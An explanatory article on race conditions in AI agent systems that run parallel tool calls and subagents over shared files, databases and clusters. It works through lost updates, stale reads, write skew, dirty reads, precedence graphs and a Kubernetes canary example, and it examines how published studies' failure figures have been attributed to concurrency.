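# Race conditions and shared-state corruption from parallel tool calls and subagents

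## Tool calls, subagents and the state they share

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order in which concurrent operations run. Database designers and operating-system programmers have dealt with such faults for decades, because their systems let many users and programs change the same data at once. AI agents now have the same problem. An agent here is a large language model with tools for reading and changing things outside itself, such as files, databases, calendars or cloud servers. The coding agents of 2026 can request several tool calls at once and start other agents that work beside them, often on the same files. Even if every agent reasons correctly from what it read, the combined result may be wrong because the data changed after an agent read it and before that agent wrote its own change.

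### The agent loop

A language model produces text, so to act it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. For example, the tool might be a command shell and the argument a command that prints a file. A program around the model, the *harness*, runs the call and returns the result. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for coding. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness also manages the *context*, which is all the text the model sees when it produces its next output.

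*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model's computation, called *inference*, ends in either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call.

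Anthropic gives an example in its developer documentation. A user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a file called `auth.ts`. The model first calls the shell to run the tests, and three fail. It then reads `auth.ts` and the test file. Next it edits `auth.ts` and runs the tests again, which now pass, and finally it replies to the user. Anthropic calls each of these four passes a *turn*, and a larger job can take dozens. (Bolin uses the same word for the entire exchange, from the user's request to the final reply.)

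The context only grows as the agent works. Bolin notes that the old prompt is deliberately kept as an exact prefix of the new one so that the provider can reuse computation from the previous query, which greatly reduces the computation needed for long sessions. It also means that the harness normally doesn't change what it has already put into the context.

### Several calls in one turn

In the third turn of Anthropic's example, the model requested an edit and a test run. If the harness started both calls at once, the tests might run against the unedited file. A set of calls that one model issues in a single turn is a *batch*, the smallest setting in which concurrency can arise.

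Claude may issue several tool calls in one response by default. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* explains that the interface prescribes no order for running them. The developer can run them all at once, one after another, or in a mix of the two, and then returns all the results in one message, each with the identifier of its call. OpenAI's models work similarly. OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers to assume that a response contains several calls, and describes a setting that limits the model to one at a time. In both systems, the model writes every call in a batch before it sees any of the results.

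Anthropic considers independent, read-only operations usually safe to run in parallel, and suggests that tools with side effects or shared state might be better run in sequence. Its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building on Claude Code's loop, lets tools that search or read files run concurrently, but runs tools that edit files or execute shell commands one at a time. Custom tools also run in sequence unless the developer labels them read-only, so their protection depends on a correct label. This rule orders the calls that one model makes in one turn, but doesn't order them relative to calls from a second agent running its own loop.

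### Several agents at once

A *subagent* is a model instance with its own context that another agent starts to do part of a task. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as taking a task, doing the work and returning only the result. This keeps material the main agent won't need again out of its context. For example, a subagent can search a large codebase and report back in a paragraph. Subagents can also finish a task faster because several can work at the same time.

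Support for subagents is now common. In March, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, listed documentation for them for Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Visual Studio Code and Cursor. Some products offer both forms of concurrency. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes agents that run tool calls in parallel and delegate pieces of a task to subagents. By default, that service allows six subagents at once, not counting the coordinating agent. Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* describes a version of Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted equivalent, that supports up to 25 concurrent threads. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on concurrency control for agents, reports that Kimi Agent Swarm coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job.

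The agents also don't need a common parent. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* lists several arrangements for Claude Code besides subagents. A user can start independent sessions in the background and check on them later. In an "agent team", an experimental feature, a lead session assigns work to other sessions and they message each other. A script can run many subagents without the model coordinating each step. A user can also open a second terminal in the same directory and start another session.

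Users do not always choose to run subagents. According to OpenAI, Codex starts them when the user asks or when a project's instructions call for delegation, but in ChatGPT Work the highest setting, Ultra, lets the model delegate suitable work without being asked. A user who types a single request may therefore have several agents working on it.

These agents have separate contexts but work in a shared environment. In OpenAI's Agents API, the coordinator and its subagents have one environment, including its filesystem, and OpenAI says that agents editing the same files must coordinate their changes. The subagents also inherit the session's credentials for external services, so they can act on the same accounts. Claude Managed Agents share a container, a filesystem and stored credentials. Teammates in a Claude Code agent team work on the same copy of the files, and Anthropic tells users to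 assign each teammate its own set. OpenAI's *Subagents* recommends starting with tasks that mostly read, such as exploration and triage, and urges more care when several agents edit code at once.

### What an agent sees, and when it saw it

In the position paper *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for concurrency control in multi-agent systems. They distinguish private from shared state by who can change it. An agent's context and reasoning are local because no other agent can directly modify them. A file, a database table or the state of a game world belongs to the environment because any agent with access can write to it. By this test, an agent's mailbox is also shared state because other agents put messages into it, even though only one agent reads it. They expect concurrency to be less risky where agents have no inputs in common.

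An agent's knowledge of the environment consists of the tool results in its context, which do not update when the environment changes. Suppose an agent reads x and the harness appends the value, v0, to its context. If another agent then changes x to v1, the first agent's later inference steps still use v0. Lyu and colleagues call the accumulated results of an agent's reads its *view*, and point out that the view reflects the change only if the agent reads x again or the surrounding system sends it a message about the change.

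Some harnesses do push such messages. Claude Code adds a note to the conversation when a file that Claude read earlier changes on disk. Anthropic describes this for files but, in the same list, mentions nothing comparable for a database row or a setting on a remote server. The old value also stays in the conversation after the note is added. Bolin describes Codex handling changes to its own configuration the same way. If the working directory changes mid-conversation, the harness appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old message unchanged. The model then has to infer from the order of the two messages which one is current.

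When a long session nears the context limit, both Claude Code and Codex replace the older part of the context with a shorter version, which is called *compaction*. The shorter version is based on the conversation, without rereading the files, so an outdated value can survive, possibly without the detail that would show when the agent read it.

### The gap between thinking and acting

Ordinary programs hold outdated values too. When a program reads a number, adds one and writes it back, other code can change the number in between, but the interval is tiny. Yang and colleagues say agents differ because of what they call a temporal asymmetry, in which a tool call completes in milliseconds while the inference between two calls takes seconds to minutes. They do not measure this, and some tools, such as test suites and deployments, can themselves run for minutes. The contrast seems right for reading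 and editing files.

A rough calculation shows how much the time between a read and a write matters. Suppose other agents change a value at random moments, on average once every T seconds. The chance of at least one change during an interval of w seconds is then 1 − e^(−w/T). If T is ten minutes and a program needs five milliseconds between its read and its write, the chance is about 1 in 120,000. If an agent spends two minutes on inference in between, the chance is 18 percent. The numbers are invented, but the comparison does not depend much on them, because small risks grow in proportion to the interval, and the agent's interval is 24,000 times as long.

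Lyu and colleagues mention that agents also read widely before they act, searching whole repositories and listing every object in a cluster. If an agent reads ten values like the one above, and each changes independently, the chance that at least one changes within the two minutes is 86 percent. Lyu and colleagues stress that most such changes may be harmless, because an agent's plan depends on only a few of the things it has read.

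Inference has no effect on the environment while it runs, so when one agent is about to act on a file's current contents, another agent looking at that file sees no sign of this.

### Two kinds of write

A *read* returns information without changing the environment, while a *write* changes it. Lyu and colleagues further divide writes by whether the new state depends on the old one.

A *blind write* sets a value regardless of what was there before, such as setting a configuration key to "off" or deleting an entry. A *read-modify-write* builds on the existing state, such as appending a line to a list or creating an entry under the next free number. The practical test is whether repeating the operation changes the result. Setting the key to "off" twice gives the same result as setting it once, whereas appending a line twice leaves two lines. Web interfaces divide requests similarly, with PUT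 and DELETE as blind writes and POST as a read-modify-write. The test is imperfect because some partial updates depend on the old state but can be repeated without changing the result. The paper cautiously counts these as read-modify-writes.

The distinction has no visible effect when an agent works alone. It matters when a write happens at the wrong time and someone has to decide whether a later correction can fix the problem.

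Agents blur the distinction between a blind write and a read-modify-write when they edit a file in two calls. An agent may read a file, spend a minute on inference and then call a tool that replaces the whole file with an edited version. Taken alone, the second call looks like a blind write because it overwrites whatever is in the file. But the new text derives from the old, so the two calls together are a read-modify-write.

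### Transactions

Database theory has terms for what should happen instead. If a bank customer with £500 in a current account and £1,000 in savings moves £100 into savings, the bank's software subtracts £100 from the current account and adds it to the savings account. A group of reads and writes that belong together, as these do, is called a *transaction*.

*Atomicity* means that a transaction takes effect completely or not at all. If the software crashes after the subtraction, the £100 must not be missing from both accounts. *Isolation* means that each transaction runs as if it were the only one, so no transaction uses another's unfinished work. Without it, a program that added up the two accounts between the subtraction and the addition would get £1,400 instead of £1,500.

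Now suppose the bank pays 10 percent interest on the savings at the same moment. The savings end at £1,210 if the transfer comes first and £1,200 if the interest does, and the bank can accept either result. But the interest program could read the £1,000 balance before the transfer raises it to £1,100. If the program then adds 10 percent to the £1,000 it read and writes £1,100 over the new balance, the customer's deposit is lost. Running the two transactions one after the other, in either order, would not have produced that balance.

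A concurrent run is *serializable* if its result equals that of running the same transactions one at a time in some order. Lyu and colleagues apply this definition to agents, requiring that every read return what the agent would have seen at its place in that order and that every object end in the state that order would have produced. They apply the requirement only to peer agents, not to a parent and its own subagents. Serializability rules out results that could only come from interleaving, but it doesn't guarantee the best order or any particular one.

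Instead of comparing a run with every possible order, database systems use a stricter test that is easier to check. The test uses a graph with a point for each transaction and an arrow from one transaction to another whenever both touched the same item, at least one wrote it, and the first touched it earlier. If the arrows form no loop, the run is serializable. In the bank example, the interest program read the savings before the transfer changed them, which gives an arrow from interest to transfer. The transfer wrote the savings before the interest program did, which gives an arrow back and forms a loop, so the run fails the test.

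The boundaries of a transaction are less obvious with agents, because an agent does not normally mark the start of one. Yang and colleagues leave the boundaries as a design choice. A transaction could be a single action, which keeps conflicts short, or a whole subtask, which means repeating a lot of work if it has to restart. Lyu and colleagues treat the agent's entire run as one transaction.

Databases have two classical ways to obtain serializable results. Under *locking*, a transaction claims each item before using it and holds the claim until the end, while others that need the item wait. Under *optimistic control*, a transaction runs without waiting, then checks whether anything it read has changed and starts over if so. Both suit transactions that last milliseconds. When the transaction is an agent's run, locking can leave every other agent that needs the item idle for minutes, and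 an agent that starts over must repeat all its inference.

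## How interleaved reads and writes corrupt shared state

Locking and optimistic control are both meant to prevent certain faults, and database researchers have named the common ones. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defines several of them as *histories*, which list reads and writes in the order they happened. In the paper's shorthand, r1[x] means transaction 1 reads item x, and w2[x] means transaction 2 writes it. Histories can also describe agents if each agent's run counts as one transaction. The clock times in the examples are invented, except those from a Kubernetes run that researchers measured.

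### Lost updates

Suppose an account record holds 100 and two subagents each process a withdrawal, agent A for 30 and agent B for 50.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | reads 100 | | 100 |
| 0:20 | | reads 100 | 100 |
| 2:00 | writes 70 | | 70 |
| 2:40 | | writes 50 | 50 |

If the agents ran one after the other, in either order, the record would end at 20. Here it ends at 50 because B subtracted its withdrawal from a balance that A had already replaced. If A had written last, it would end at 70. The account has paid out 80 either way, so the record is too high by the amount of the overwritten withdrawal.

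This is a *lost update*. A's write disappears because B overwrites it with a value computed from what B read before A wrote. In shorthand the pattern is r1[x] … w2[x] … w1[x], where B is transaction 1 and A is transaction 2. Berenson and colleagues point out that transaction 2's update is lost even if transaction 2 has committed. The confirmation A received at 2:00 was therefore accurate, and it remains in A's context after B has erased the write.

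Files can lose updates even when the agents' edits are unrelated. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent speeds up a function in `utils.py` while another fixes a bug in a different function of the same file. Both start from the same version, and each writes the whole file back. The second write replaces the first, so the final file contains the later agent's change but not the earlier one's.

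Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, produced lost updates in Letta, where several agents can share a block of text as memory. Khan attached four agents to one block and asked them all at once to read the plan in it and append their next step. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 appends were lost without an error. The remaining six are consistent with each round keeping only its last write. Letta's documentation warns about concurrent edits and advises a separate section for each agent, so Khan was testing the default setup without that safeguard, under a load likely to break it.

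Letta puts the current text of the block into an agent's context before every inference step. Khan concludes from this that no agent acted on outdated text, and that the only fault was in how the writes overwrote each other. But an append can be lost only if the text that replaced it did not include it, so the model or server that produced that text must have worked from a copy from before the append.

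Khan also reproduced a bug in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which the to-do list appeared during a run but was gone at the end. A later step had sent an empty value for the list, which replaced the earlier value because deer-flow keeps the last write by default. That step ran after the others, so the bug shows the danger of a last-write-wins rule but is weaker evidence of a race.

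### Stale reads

A *stale read* is a value that an agent still relies on after someone else has changed it. This can happen even when the agents write to different objects. Yang and colleagues give the example of two agents working on one codebase. At 0:00, agent A reads `utils.py`, which defines the function `f_A`, and starts planning a new file, `main.py`, that will use it. At 1:00, agent B renames the function to `func_A`. At 3:00, A writes `main.py`, which imports `f_A`, and the import fails because that name no longer exists.

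Khan calls this *stale generation* and gives a precise condition for it. One agent reads an item at time r, another agent writes to that item at time s, and the first agent makes its own write at time t. The condition holds if r < s < t and the value written at s differs from the value read at r. In the example, r is 0:00, s is 1:00 and t is 3:00.

The condition identifies agents with outdated inputs, but some of these agents still produce correct outputs. If `main.py` had needed only some other function from `utils.py`, the rename would have met the condition without doing any harm. Khan measured how often an agent's decision changed in such cases. The rate was 0 percent for an agent that produced its part independently and 100 percent for one that acted as an assessor. A count of stale reads can therefore greatly overstate the number of wrong results.

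Messages also go stale. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, agent A broadcasts a plan and agent B sends a correction, but agent C starts the original plan before the correction arrives.

### Write skew

Agents can also jointly break a rule that each of them obeyed individually. In an example from Berenson and colleagues, a set of job tasks may total at most 8 hours and currently totals 7. If two agents both read that total and each adds a one-hour task, the new total is 9 hours.

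| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | adds up the tasks, gets 7 | | 7 |
| 0:15 | | adds up the tasks, gets 7 | 7 |
| 2:00 | adds a one-hour task | | 8 |
| 2:30 | | adds a one-hour task | 9 |

If either agent had finished before the other began, the later one would have counted 8 hours and stopped. Unlike the lost update, this interleaving leaves both new tasks in the list, and each is valid on its own.

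The general name for this is *write skew*. Two transactions read the same data, each writes a different part of it, and the two writes together violate a constraint. Berenson and colleagues define it for two existing items, such as two bank accounts where one may be overdrawn as long as the combined balance stays at zero or above. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) gives a typical history, r1[x] r1[y] r2[x] r2[y] w1[x] w2[y], which leaves both items at zero even though a constraint forbids it. The task list has the same fault, but with an open-ended set of records instead of x and y.

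*Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) illustrates write skew with a hospital roster. A program takes a doctor off call only if at least two are on call. Alice and Bob are on call when two copies of the program run at once, and each copy counts two doctors. One removes Alice and the other removes Bob, which leaves nobody on call. Locks on the rows being written do not prevent this, because Alice and Bob have separate rows.

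### Dirty reads

In a *dirty read*, a transaction reads a value that another transaction has written but not yet committed. If the writer then undoes its work, the reader has used a value that, in Berenson and colleagues' words, "was never committed and so never really existed".

In a variation on Khan's travel-booking scenario, several agents share a record of the trip date, 14 June. At 0:00, agent A changes the date to 21 June and starts looking for flights. Agent B reads the new date at 0:30 and books a hotel for it at 1:00. At 2:00, A finds no seats on the 21st and changes the date back to the 14th, which leaves the hotel booked for the wrong night.

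The date B read was still current when B booked, so checking it again just before booking would not have helped. The date became wrong only afterwards, when A withdrew it.

Databases can prevent dirty reads by hiding or locking a transaction's changes until it commits. Agents often have no equivalent. Lyu and colleagues point out that an agent's change to a live cluster or an outside service takes effect immediately. If we treat an agent's whole run as a transaction, every read of another agent's unfinished work is a dirty read. Many of these reads are harmless, but agents often try a change, test it and revert it, and another agent that read the change in the meantime may have built on something that no longer exists.

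The error can also spread. If agent C arranges a taxi to B's hotel, the taxi is wrong too. Khan calls this a *causal cascade*, in which an operation stays in place after something it depended on has been withdrawn. Khan tested it with models from three families in a triage task where a supervisor could retract its plan. Depending on the model, supervisors retracted their plans in 0, 15.5 and 44.5 percent of sessions. Without protection, all 120 retractions left behind work that depended on the retracted plan. Because the task was built for the test, this result is less informative than how much the models differed in how often they retracted.

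A dirty read can cause errors even if no transaction is rolled back. For example, a program that adds up two accounts halfway through a transfer can get the wrong total. Berenson and colleagues therefore argue for a broad definition that covers every read of uncommitted data.

### The precedence graph

The loop test for serializability works on all of these schedules. Its graph, called the *precedence graph*, here has one node per agent. Three kinds of dependency give an arrow from A to B:

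- *Read-from*: A writes an item and B reads what A wrote.
- *Write-order*: A writes an item and B writes it afterwards.
- *Read-then-overwritten*, which database researchers call an antidependency: A reads an item and B writes it afterwards.

An arrow from A to B means that A must come before B in any equivalent serial order. In a read-then-overwritten dependency, A comes first because it saw the item as it was before B's change, even if A finishes much later. If the arrows form no cycle, the agents can be ordered so that every arrow points forward, and running them one at a time in that order gives the same result. If the arrows form a cycle, no equivalent serial order exists, because an agent would have to come before itself.

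In the withdrawal schedule, A read the record before B wrote 50, which gives an arrow from A to B. B also read the record before A wrote 70, which gives an arrow from B to A. The hours schedule has the same cycle, because each agent read data that the other then changed, but it has no arrow for write order, because the agents added different tasks. This cycle exists only if a search counts as a read of everything that could match it. Ports and Grittner apply that rule to databases. If one transaction searches for all rows that meet a condition and another then inserts such a row, the searching transaction comes first in their graph.

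Interleaving may not have caused the broken import in `main.py`. A read `utils.py` before B changed it, so there is an arrow from A to B. If that is the only arrow, the run is serializable, with A first and B second. In that order, A would finish `main.py` and B would then rename the function without looking for code that used it, so the import would still break and the fault would lie in how B did its job.

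A careful B would search the codebase for uses of `f_A` and update them. If B searched before A added `main.py`, it missed a file it should have found, which gives an arrow from B to A and closes the cycle. The broken import is a race only in that case. Lyu and colleagues likewise assume that a failure is one of specification if some serial order of the tasks already fails.

For the dirty read, the graph depends on how the write is undone. Berenson and colleagues include only committed transactions in the graph, so a transaction that the database rolled back has no node. But when an agent restores an old value itself, the restoration counts as an ordinary write. B read the date that A had written, and A then wrote the date again, so the graph has arrows in both directions between A and B.

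An agent that only reads can also complete a cycle. Ports and Grittner describe an accounting system that files each receipt under the current batch number. A clerk program reads the number, say 12. Another program closes the batch by raising the number to 13. A report program reads 13, treats batch 12 as complete and totals it. Then the clerk program files its receipt under 12, so the published total is wrong. Without the report program, the run would be serializable, because the result would be the same as if the clerk program had finished before the batch closed. A subagent that only gathers information can produce a wrong report in the same way, and its parent may then act on it.

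The test has two limitations. It is stricter than serializability, so it sometimes raises a false alarm. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each set configuration keys x and y, and their writes land in the order w1[x] w2[x] w2[y] w1[y]. Berenson and colleagues use this order to show how x and y can end up with mismatched values, and its write-order arrows form a cycle. If a third agent then sets both keys, it overwrites the mismatch and leaves the same final state as a serial run, but the cycle remains. The graph also requires a record of everything each agent read. Lyu and colleagues note that a general program does not divide into a read set and a write set as a database query does, which makes the graph hard to draw for agents that work through a command shell.

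### The canary run

Lyu and colleagues recorded a complete example on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines. A *deployment* specifies which packaged program, or *image*, to run and how many copies. A faulty update had set three deployments (geo, profile and reservation) to the wrong image.

The repair agent's task, taken from the benchmark AIOpsLab, was to find every affected deployment and restore the correct image. The release agent had to prepare a *canary* for geo, a second deployment that would later take a small share of the live traffic. Its instructions were to read geo's current image and create `geo-canary` with the same image and no running copies yet.

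| Seconds | Repair agent | Release agent |
|---|---|---|
| start | lists the deployments and finds three on the wrong image | |
| 4.5 | | reads geo's image, which is still the wrong one |
| 6.1 | | creates geo-canary with that image |
| 8.2 | restores the correct image on all three | |

Both agents reported success, but the cluster ended up with a canary running the bad image. This could not have happened if the agents had run one after the other, in either order. If the repair agent goes first, the release agent reads the corrected image and copies it. If the release agent goes first, it copies the bad image, but the repair agent then finds and fixes all four faulty deployments.

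The graph has the matching cycle. The release agent must come before the repair agent because it read geo's image before the repair agent overwrote it. But the repair agent must also come before the release agent, because it listed the deployments before the release agent added one. The repair agent changed three existing deployments and the release agent created a new one, so they never wrote the same object. A rule that gave each agent its own objects to write would have allowed everything they did.

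The release agent's value was still correct when it created the canary, and became outdated about two seconds later. The release agent created the canary after the repair agent had done its listing but before it made the repairs based on that listing.

Lyu and colleagues say of the run that "No stronger model would act differently". That seems right for the release agent, which was told to copy the image it found, but less certain for the repair agent, which saw the new canary in its closing check and judged it to be outside the incident. A more suspicious agent might have compared the canary's image with the correct one. Still, this would catch the error only if an agent happened to look again after the other had finished.

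Running together, the agents took 31.8 seconds, against 50.2 seconds one after the other. Lyu and colleagues designed the release task to collide with the repair, so the run shows how the fault arises and is no guide to its frequency. (They also replayed it under several forms of coordination.)

### How the length of the gap changes the risk

The repair agent acted on a list that was only about eight seconds old. When agents' tasks are not chosen to collide, the risk depends much more on how long each agent relies on a reading. The earlier formula for the chance of an intervening change can illustrate this, again with invented rates. If others write to an object at random times at rate λ, the chance of at least one write in a gap of length T is 1 − e^(−λT).

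λ is the sum of the other agents' write rates, so the model also covers larger groups. If each of the other agents writes the object once every five minutes on average, λ is 0.2 per minute with one other agent and 0.8 per minute with four.

| Gap between read and write | One other agent | Four other agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0.003% | 0.013% |
| 10 seconds | 3.3% | 12% |
| 3 minutes | 45% | 91% |

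The gap between an agent's read and the write that depends on it could plausibly be three minutes, compared with ten milliseconds in an ordinary program. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from the daily work of 43 developers. Requests took 4.3 minutes on average from the user's message to the final answer, but they varied widely. The median request involved only two tool calls, and one in ten involved thirty or more. The gap can be shorter than the request if the agent reads a file halfway through and writes soon afterwards. It can also be longer, because the context persists from one request to the next, so a file read before the user's lunch break may still guide an edit made after it.

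Slow inference accounts for much of the gap, though the proportion varies with the work, so a faster model would shorten only part of it. In the benchmarks of *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), inference took 71 to 98 percent of the running time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that tools took 54 to 73 percent for agents that spent a time budget largely on running code. Zhu and colleagues found that the 4 percent of tool calls lasting longer than a minute took up 85 percent of all tool time. The formula contains only T, so an agent that waits three minutes for a test suite runs the same risk as one that spends three minutes on inference.

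The model's assumptions can make its estimate too high or too low. Gaps vary in length, and because the curve flattens as T grows, the average risk is lower than the risk at the average gap. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution with a mean of three minutes, the risk with one other agent is λT/(1 + λT), or 37.5 percent instead of 45. But subagents that start together on one job may read and write at about the same time, as Khan's four agents did in Letta, which makes the risk higher than the formula gives.

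### Why the damage looks like a model error

Every tool call in each of these schedules can succeed. The database accepts either 50 or 20, and a canary with no running copies triggers no alarm until it receives traffic. Ports and Grittner describe the same problem in ordinary databases, where such faults typically appear as silent corruption that people discover much later and cannot easily reproduce.

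The Wisconsin court system, one of the organisations behind their work, kept data that included the status of warrants. It had hundreds of tables and more than 20 full-time programmers writing new queries, which made it infeasible to check each query against every other that might run at the same time. Agents choose their operations during the run, so nobody can check them in advance.

People who find the damage can easily blame the model. Models sometimes invent functions and import them, so an import of a nonexistent function looks like a hallucination, and a balance of 50 where 20 is correct could pass for bad arithmetic. Khan notes that a record of operations is not enough to distinguish a hallucinated write from one based on a stale read. Yang and colleagues add that people tend to attribute such failures to poor coordination or communication between agents. Rerunning the task can reinforce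 the misdiagnosis, because an agent that runs alone the next time gets the right answer, and the difference looks like normal variation in the model's output.

The faulty agent's own transcript does not help much because it is consistent. It shows `f_A` in `utils.py` and then an import of `f_A`. The rename is in another agent's transcript. Zhu and colleagues note that Claude Code and Codex both timestamp every event in their session logs, so an investigator can merge the two logs and see that the rename came between the read and the import.

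## How often multi-agent failures are concurrency failures

A race leaves little trace in any single agent's transcript, so researchers classifying failed runs can easily mistake it for another kind of failure. Yang and colleagues argue in an ICML 2026 position paper that many failures usually blamed on communication or coordination are "fundamentally concurrency control problems". Their examples, such as the broken import and the lost edit in `utils.py`, show convincingly that a race can look like poor coordination. To show that such cases are common, they rely mainly on figures from two earlier studies.

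Yang and colleagues' position paper attributes failures reported in two studies to concurrency faults. In MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems, 36.9 percent of failures fall under "inter-agent misalignment", which Yang and colleagues attribute to stale reads and inconsistent state. They also cite two figures from Silo-Bench, a benchmark for groups of agents that each hold part of the data: 37.2 percent for "premature submission" and 29.9 percent for "consensus failure". They trace the first to missing *barriers* (points where every agent must wait for the others) and the second to conflicting concurrent states. Neither study counted concurrency faults, so these causes are Yang and colleagues' own interpretation.

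### What MAST counted

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied why multi-agent systems often do barely better than a single agent on benchmarks. They collected *traces*, the full logs of runs, from seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, which imitate the staff of a software company. Six experts identified 14 kinds of failure in the traces and grouped them into specification issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. Human annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model applying the same labels reached 0.77, and the researchers used it to extend the labelling to 1,642 traces.

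The 36.9 percent comes from an earlier version of the study with a little over 200 traces. In the current version, the six kinds of inter-agent misalignment add up to about 32.3 percent. Lyu and colleagues also cite the older figure, as "more than a third", and say that the category includes agents acting on the same resource unaware of each other. None of the six definitions describes that situation, although a race could produce some of them:

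| Kind of misalignment | What the label covers | How a race could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts for no good reason and loses progress | Another agent overwrites the shared history |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | Hardly at all |
| Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | An agent follows a plan that another has since changed |
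| Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something important that it knows | Hardly at all, unless the message was merely late |
| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | The input arrives after the agent has started to act |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning | Hardly at all |

Reasoning-action mismatch is the largest of the six kinds, at 13.2 percent, but it is the one that race conditions explain least well. An agent that reads stale data still acts consistently with its reasoning, and only the facts behind that reasoning are out of date. The other five kinds total about 19 percent, and two of them have little to do with timing.

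The systems' design makes races even less likely. Going by the study's descriptions, only HyperAgent, a coding system in which a planner hands work to specialised agents, runs agents in parallel. MetaGPT works like an assembly line, with each agent taking over what the previous one finished. If one agent always finishes before the next begins, no race can occur.

Agents that take turns can still act on stale data, because one agent's work may span several turns. Suppose agent A reads a file in its first turn, agent B edits the file in the next, and A then writes from its old copy. B's edit is lost even though the two never ran at the same time. If the turns follow a fixed order, the fault doesn't depend on which agent is faster, so it is a stale read but not a race in the usual sense. Some of the misalignment failures in MAST could be of this kind, but the labels don't show how many.

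Khan draws the opposite conclusion from the same study. Khan considers MAST a record of cognitive and coordination failures, and says concurrency failures are largely absent from it because current benchmarks do not make agents compete for shared state. Khan's reading fits MAST's systems and definitions better than Yang and colleagues' reading does. It also means that a low count of races in MAST would be weak evidence about the coding agents of 2026, which often share files.

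### What Silo-Bench counted

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), three of whom also wrote the position paper, tested in *Silo-Bench* whether agents can compute an answer when no single agent has all the data. For each task, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, they split the input equally among the agents, and every agent had to submit the answer for the whole input. They ran every combination of 30 tasks, six group sizes from 2 to 100 agents, three open-weight models and three means of communication, for a total of 1,620 runs.

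In each round, all the agents act in parallel, and their messages arrive at the start of the next round. Liu and colleagues used rules to find three kinds of failure in the logs. In a premature submission, an agent submits before it has heard from enough of the others. In a consensus failure, the agents submit more than one answer. In a computation error, an agent receives all the data but still gets the answer wrong. Two annotators reviewed a sample of runs, with a kappa of 0.87.

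Yang and colleagues add the first two percentages and report "67.1% of failures", but the published counts don't support that figure. The counts imply that 301 runs were analysed and 153 of them succeeded, so the percentages are shares of all analysed runs, including the successes. The sum also counts 67 runs twice because they had both faults. Counting each run once leaves 135 runs with at least one of the two faults, or 45 percent of those analysed.

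The share of failed runs that had a premature submission could be anywhere from 61 to 88 percent of the 148 failures, based on the published overlaps, which also imply that a few runs with a premature submission succeeded anyway. The sample also has an unusually high success rate. About half of its runs succeeded, while agents using DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, submitted the right answer in only 36.9 percent of all their runs.

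Whether the failures are races matters more than these corrections. In one premature submission, an agent computing a checksum submitted 208 instead of the correct 114 after receiving data from only 28 of the 100 agents. This resembles a race in an ordinary parallel program, where one thread uses a result before the others have delivered their parts, and a barrier is the usual fix. But this agent decided too early that it had enough data, even though its instructions gave the number of agents and it could have waited until the next round. Speed also gave no agent an advantage, because none could move on until the round ended.

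The test of serial order supports the same conclusion. If the agents ran one after another, the first would have to submit before any other had sent it anything, so it could not compute an answer that depended on the others' data. Nearly every serial order in Silo-Bench fails this way, so the failure counts as a specification failure under the rule that Lyu and colleagues use. Serializability describes agents that could each have done their work alone, but these tasks require agents to exchange information while they run.

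Consensus failure matches concurrency failure even less closely, since one wrong answer among a hundred is enough for the label. In one run, 97 of 100 agents submitted 1182, two submitted other values, and the remaining agent's answer is not listed. In 52 of the 90 consensus failures, at least one agent also made a computation error, which can produce a second answer without any conflict over shared state.

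Whether the agents write shared state depends on how they communicate. With direct messages or broadcasts, one message doesn't replace another, and no agent can change another's part of the input. The third arrangement is a shared store of named entries. If two agents write to the same entry, the later write replaces the earlier one, so updates can be lost.

If lost updates caused many failures, the store should do clearly worse than messages. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the success rate was 31.5 percent with the store, 40.4 percent with broadcasts and 38.9 percent with direct messages. But with the other two models, the store beat broadcasts, 16.0 percent to 14.4 percent and 9.5 percent to 4.5 percent. Liu and colleagues do not report how many entries agents overwrote, and they attribute the store's weaker results to the agents' reasoning about shared state.

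The position paper also claims that the benchmark's *relative coordination cost* "reaches 100% at high contention". This metric is the fraction of a single agent's success rate that a group loses when the data is split up. It reached 100 percent for GPT-OSS-120B on the hardest tasks with 50 or more agents. However, Liu and colleagues varied the number of agents and the type of task, not how often agents competed for the same item. The largest groups did worst, even though messages per pair of agents fell with group size, from 2.80 in groups of two to 0.14 in groups of a hundred with DeepSeek-V3.1.

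Yang and colleagues say that systems with disjoint inputs run a lower concurrency risk and may instead suffer from poor reasoning, planning or communication. They add that their framework may not apply where agents work out their own ways of communicating. Silo-Bench gives every agent a separate input and leaves the agents to organise themselves, so these limits largely exclude it from their claim.

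### The position paper's other evidence

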